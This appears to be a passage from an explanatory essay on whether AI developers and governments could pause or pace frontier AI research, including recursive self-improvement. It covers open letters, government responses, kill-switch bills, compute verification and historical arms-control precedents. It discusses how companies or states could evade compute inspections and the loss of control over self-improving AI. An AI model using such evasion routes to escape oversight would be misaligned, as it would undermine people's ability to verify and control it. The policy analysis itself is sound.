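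With these numbers, checking is enough once the risk reaches about 44%. If racing alone were worth 60 points instead of 90, the threshold would be 17%. Agreement therefore gets easier as people become more worried, or if a cheat can't get very far ahead. Real companies have several rivals and disagree about the risk, which makes agreement harder.

### What AI companies and their staff asked for

In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It thought a pause by one company would mainly change who was in front. A credible agreement would need several companies in more than one country, and rules for what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Nobody can yet verify such a pause, so for now the promise does not require Anthropic to slow down. But a company that would hold back if it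 could trust its rivals would probably make the same promise.

As Gizmodo notes, a 2023 open letter signed by Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, among others, had already called for a six-month pause. The leading companies ignored it. The letter of July 28, 2026, "Pacing the Frontier", came from inside those companies. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, including Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI unit. A copy of that day's list, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), shows 267 anonymous signatures. The total later passed 1,300.

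The letter's signatories asked the US government to back international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of AI research done by AI. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, told Nolan (2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*) that they did not want a pause but wanted to be able to have one later.

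OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, but most of their employees didn't sign it. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, gives a rough count from the first evening, when 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed. Senior researchers were much more likely to sign, and nobody prominent from Musk's xAI did.

Nate Soares called the letter progress but thought it played down the danger. He objected to the word "pace" and wanted the letter to say that society may need to stop before automated research gets out of control. He also doubted that the security measures and oversight the letter mentions would hold back a self-improving superintelligence. A reader of thezvi's post expected the letter to achieve little, like physicists' opposition to nuclear weapons, because the US government was unwilling to give international bodies control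 over a key military technology.

Fist and Khan, of the research group Institute for Progress, complained that "pacing" was vague and that slowing AI could delay new medicines and other benefits. They also worried that governments without a plan would act drastically once the public demanded action. They proposed setting thresholds for the riskiest kinds of automated AI research and giving companies incentives to move people and compute from that research to safety work and practical uses of AI. This would sacrifice fewer benefits than a general slowdown, but someone would have to make sure the compute stayed in those uses. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model, most of the freed compute went into similar research on other models.

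Companies can stop for a short time without any agreement. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic paused training on new models after the break-ins of July 2026, then largely restarted once they had strengthened their safeguards. Neither introduced a formal pause. New York Assemblymember Alex Bores pointed out that companies' lobbying can contradict their warnings, citing OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in several states (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*).

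In a September letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), the legislators who led the drafting of three state AI safety laws asked the companies to immediately set up a mutually agreed framework for pacing, without waiting for Washington. One difficulty is that competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Anthropic has asked for a mechanism that is "lawful" as well as verifiable, and a government could provide one by passing a law or granting an exemption.

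### How governments answered

The US government refused to slow down. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued on September 8 that the US had no choice "because the Chinese won't pause", according to the Center for American Progress. A week later, Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop* that China's foreign ministry had also rejected the American companies' calls to slow down and warned against "fear-mongering".

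Yet the US had just shown that it could hold models back. Over the summer, export controls led Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These measures restricted who could use finished models but did not stop the companies from using AI to develop the next ones, which is what matters for a takeoff.

On September 21, 2026, a group of 22 leaders, including Germany's chancellor, the president of the European Commission and the prime ministers of Canada and Singapore, published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. They asked companies to accept compulsory testing before release, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore a new institution that could enable verification and call states together when AI reached certain levels of capability. They did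 not ask anybody to slow down, and no leader from the US or China signed.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against dangerous AI, thought this was a good first step but not enough. In *Statement*, its policy director Brakel (2026) asked countries to press companies to immediately limit recursive self-improvement until research had made it safe. He also wanted governments to invest in hardware that could verify a future agreement between the US and China.

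Later meetings produced commitments on testing but none on speed. In November, six governments signed a declaration in Paris with Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and other companies. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) commits them to common methods for evaluating models and to independent outside evaluation. Two weeks later, the main message of a UN summit on AI safety in Barbados was that AI development should be "human-centric and well-governed", according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*.

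Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in September that the US and China would have a direct channel for reporting serious AI incidents to each other. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the two governments also planned to exchange methods for testing models before release, but that Trump was reluctant to add new restrictions. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out that the dialogue included no commitment to slow AI development.

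When the presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump opposed global rules and Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people should always take part in military decisions that use AI. This agreement shows that the two governments can agree on some limits while they compete, although it doesn't cover research inside companies.

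American lawmakers have gone further than their government, at least on paper:

- The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would make developers of the most powerful systems keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies.
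- A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.
- Representative Ro Khanna planned a bill to ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, with criminal penalties, according to Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*.
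- California lawmakers introduced a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI on December 7, along with safety standards and emergency shutdown plans, as KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports.

None of these was law in early December. Lieu has some influence as the incoming chair of the House Democratic caucus, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that he wants Congress to pass his bill before the new session begins. The bill would not slow research by itself, but any enforced pause would need the power to order a shutdown. Frazier (2026) objects in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers have not made clear who would use that power, on what, and when.

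A ban on self-improving AI is harder to define. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, so a broad ban would outlaw ordinary work at every AI company. A narrow ban, covering only AI that builds its successor with no people involved, would let a company automate 99% of the work and keep one person to approve the result. A company could also avoid a state law by moving the work elsewhere.

### What inspectors would have to check

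An agreement between rivals needs a way to detect cheating, and inspectors would start by tracking chips. Only a few factories can make the most advanced AI chips, so an agreement could register each new chip at the factory and require its owner to report its location. Inspectors would visit a random sample of sites and count the chips there. Chips sold before the register began would be the hardest to trace, and a country with its own factories could leave some of the chips it makes unregistered.

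Large data centres are difficult to hide. A site with 100,000 leading chips draws well over 100 megawatts, about as much as 100,000 homes, and needs cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. But locating the chips doesn't show what they are being used for. The same chips can train a new model, run an old one for customers or forecast the weather. This is partly why Anthropic thinks a training run is far easier to conceal than a missile silo.

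Inspectors could check a company's computing work by rerunning random entries from a log of everything its chips did, using a computer the inspectors trust. This works only if an honest repeat gives exactly the same result. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute found, in research thezvi cites, that it does if the company reports enough detail. If 1% of the log entries were false, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of catching at least one. The company would also have to account for all of its chips' time and protect its trade secrets during inspections.

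None of this would catch a training run at an undeclared site. A cheat could also split the run between many small sites, though this is slower because the chips constantly have to exchange results. Intelligence agencies might notice the electricity use or the purchases, or hear about the run from an employee. An agreement can work without every attempt being caught, as long as the chance of discovery and the penalty are high enough to deter cheating.

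Research that needs little compute is the hardest to detect. An experiment on a hundred chips looks like ordinary work at a university or small company. An idea for a better training method gives inspectors nothing physical to photograph, and anyone who has it can send it abroad in seconds. Enforcing a ban on such research would require monitoring what thousands of people write and discuss, which would carry a great risk of abuse.

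It would also weaken every other limit. If better algorithms keep halving the compute needed for a given result every eight months, a system that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 4,400 after three years and 550 after five. Progress would probably be slower than that if researchers couldn't test their ideas at scale. But a fixed limit on the size of training runs would still gradually stop working, so governments would have to keep lowering it.

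More organisations would then be able to cheat. If five could cheat and each had a 2% chance of trying in any year, there would be a 60% chance of no attempt in five years. With twenty such organisations, the chance would be 13%. Verification is therefore better suited to a pause of a few years than to a permanent ban.

Recursive self-improvement is easier to police than AI research in general, because AI systems that do the research need chips to run. A secret team of people could develop ideas on a few hundred chips, but a company that wanted 10,000 agents to work around the clock and test their results would need a large data centre. Inspectors would still have to distinguish agents that do AI research from agents that build websites, which they could do from logs of the agents' work but not from electricity bills.

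### How close China is

Bessent's argument depends on how quickly China would overtake America if America stopped. In April 2026 he put the American lead at three to six months, according to the Miami Herald's *Scott Bessent has an urgent message for all Americans*. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in November he said China was probably "many years behind" in its effort to build its own chips. Both remarks could be right, but they don't explain how Chinese companies stay so close with weaker chips.

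Chinese companies are also limited in which chips they can buy from America. Bessent said that the most advanced chip Nvidia may sell to China is the H200, a second-tier product, and that Chinese companies had ordered few of them. A company with a tenth of its rival's computing power would need ten months for a training run that took the rival one month. Chinese companies can also rent computers abroad, although the US moved to restrict that in November, according to AsiaOne.

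Distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, may be part of the answer. According to the Center for American Progress, White House officials publicly accused Chinese companies, including Moonshot AI, of distilling American models after Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026. In September, the US government issued a security warning about the practice.

If followers learn partly from the leader's models, they slow down when the leader does. Suppose Chinese companies are four and a half months behind and American companies stop for a year. If the Chinese companies kept their full pace, they would finish the year seven and a half months ahead. If 60% of their progress comes from American models, they might still catch up in four and a half months, because they could still copy the existing models. After that they would have only their own research and would progress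 at 40% of their old pace, finishing the year three months ahead.

Nobody has measured that 60%, and the true share may be lower, partly because Chinese companies also publish original research. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) argues that Chinese policymakers have strong incentives to build a fully independent chip supply, and that China already leads in AI for machines in the physical world. A long pause would give the chip effort time to succeed. A thief who copied an American model's weights would not need to distil anything, so the US could lose its whole lead at once during a pause without good security.

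A pause of three to six months would be long enough for the safety task left over in the earlier example, and the US could adopt one without China's consent. American companies' closest rivals are mostly other American companies. A federal law could make them all stop at the same time, which would remove the reason each gives for not stopping alone. Competition with China limits how long such a pause could last, but it doesn't explain why the US hasn't had one.

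A longer pause would need China to join. The foreign ministry's September statement supports Bessent's prediction that it wouldn't. But in CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin calls the belief that China would keep going if America slowed down "complete BS". The Center for American Progress suggests that China has a reason to agree, because an uncontrolled AI could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power. It also describes a post in which Chinese state television asked both sides to separate real security threats from technological competition, and asked the US to prove that any rules would bind its own companies too. The post was widely read as setting conditions for the September talks.

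China can make such statements without committing to anything, and it has reasons to want the US to slow down. But nobody has tested the prediction that China would refuse a slowdown, because the US government rejected one before offering it to China.

### Earlier agreements to hold back

Vinge's claim is about technology in general, so past attempts at restraint are relevant:

| Case | What people agreed to stop | How long it lasted | How AI differs |
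|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Certain experiments that moved genes between organisms | About seven months, then safety rules | Companies already earn large sums from it |
| Nuclear test moratorium, 1958–61 | All nuclear tests by the US, Britain and the Soviet Union | Nearly three years | A training run doesn't shake the ground |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Developing, making and storing germ weapons | Still in force, with a major Soviet violation until about 1992 | The dangerous product is also the useful one |
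| INF Treaty, 1987 | Land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres | 31 years | Software can't be counted like missiles |

The pause in genetic research is the most encouraging case. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off experiments that might create dangerous bacteria or spread cancer viruses. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied. In February 1975, at a conference in Asilomar, California, they replaced the moratorium with precautions matched to the risk of each experiment. But the pause was probably easier to keep because few laboratories could do the work, public agencies paid for most of it, and the first company based on the technique was not founded until 1976.

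The nuclear test moratorium shows that a pause without firm terms can last for years and then collapse. The US, the UK and the Soviet Union stopped testing in November 1958 while they negotiated a treaty. France, which had not joined, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. In September 1961, after the three had gone almost three years without testing, the Soviet Union resumed with a long series of tests it had already prepared, including the largest nuclear explosion ever. The US followed within weeks. In 1963 the three signed a treaty that banned all tests except those underground, which were the hardest to detect from a distance.

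President Nixon ended the American germ weapons programme in 1969 without waiting for other countries to do the same, largely because nuclear weapons made it unnecessary. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly expanded its own programme, which employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in what looked like civilian drug research. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. The United States suspected a violation, but the convention had no inspectors to investigate, and Russia admitted the programme only in 1992.

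Under the INF Treaty, the US and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles in three years. Each let the other's inspectors visit its bases and watch the gates of a missile factory for thirteen years. The treaty ended in 2019, when the US withdrew after accusing Russia of building a banned missile. Anthropic cites the treaty as proof that rivals can verify an agreement on complex technology, but warns that such verification systems took decades to build, which is more time than AI developers have.

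Inspectors can find and count the expensive equipment that large training runs depend on, as they can with missiles. Small-scale research is easier to hide, much as the Soviet germ programme was hidden for almost twenty years behind laboratories with an innocent purpose. An agreement that covered only large runs would let that research continue, and would work only until the research made large runs unnecessary.
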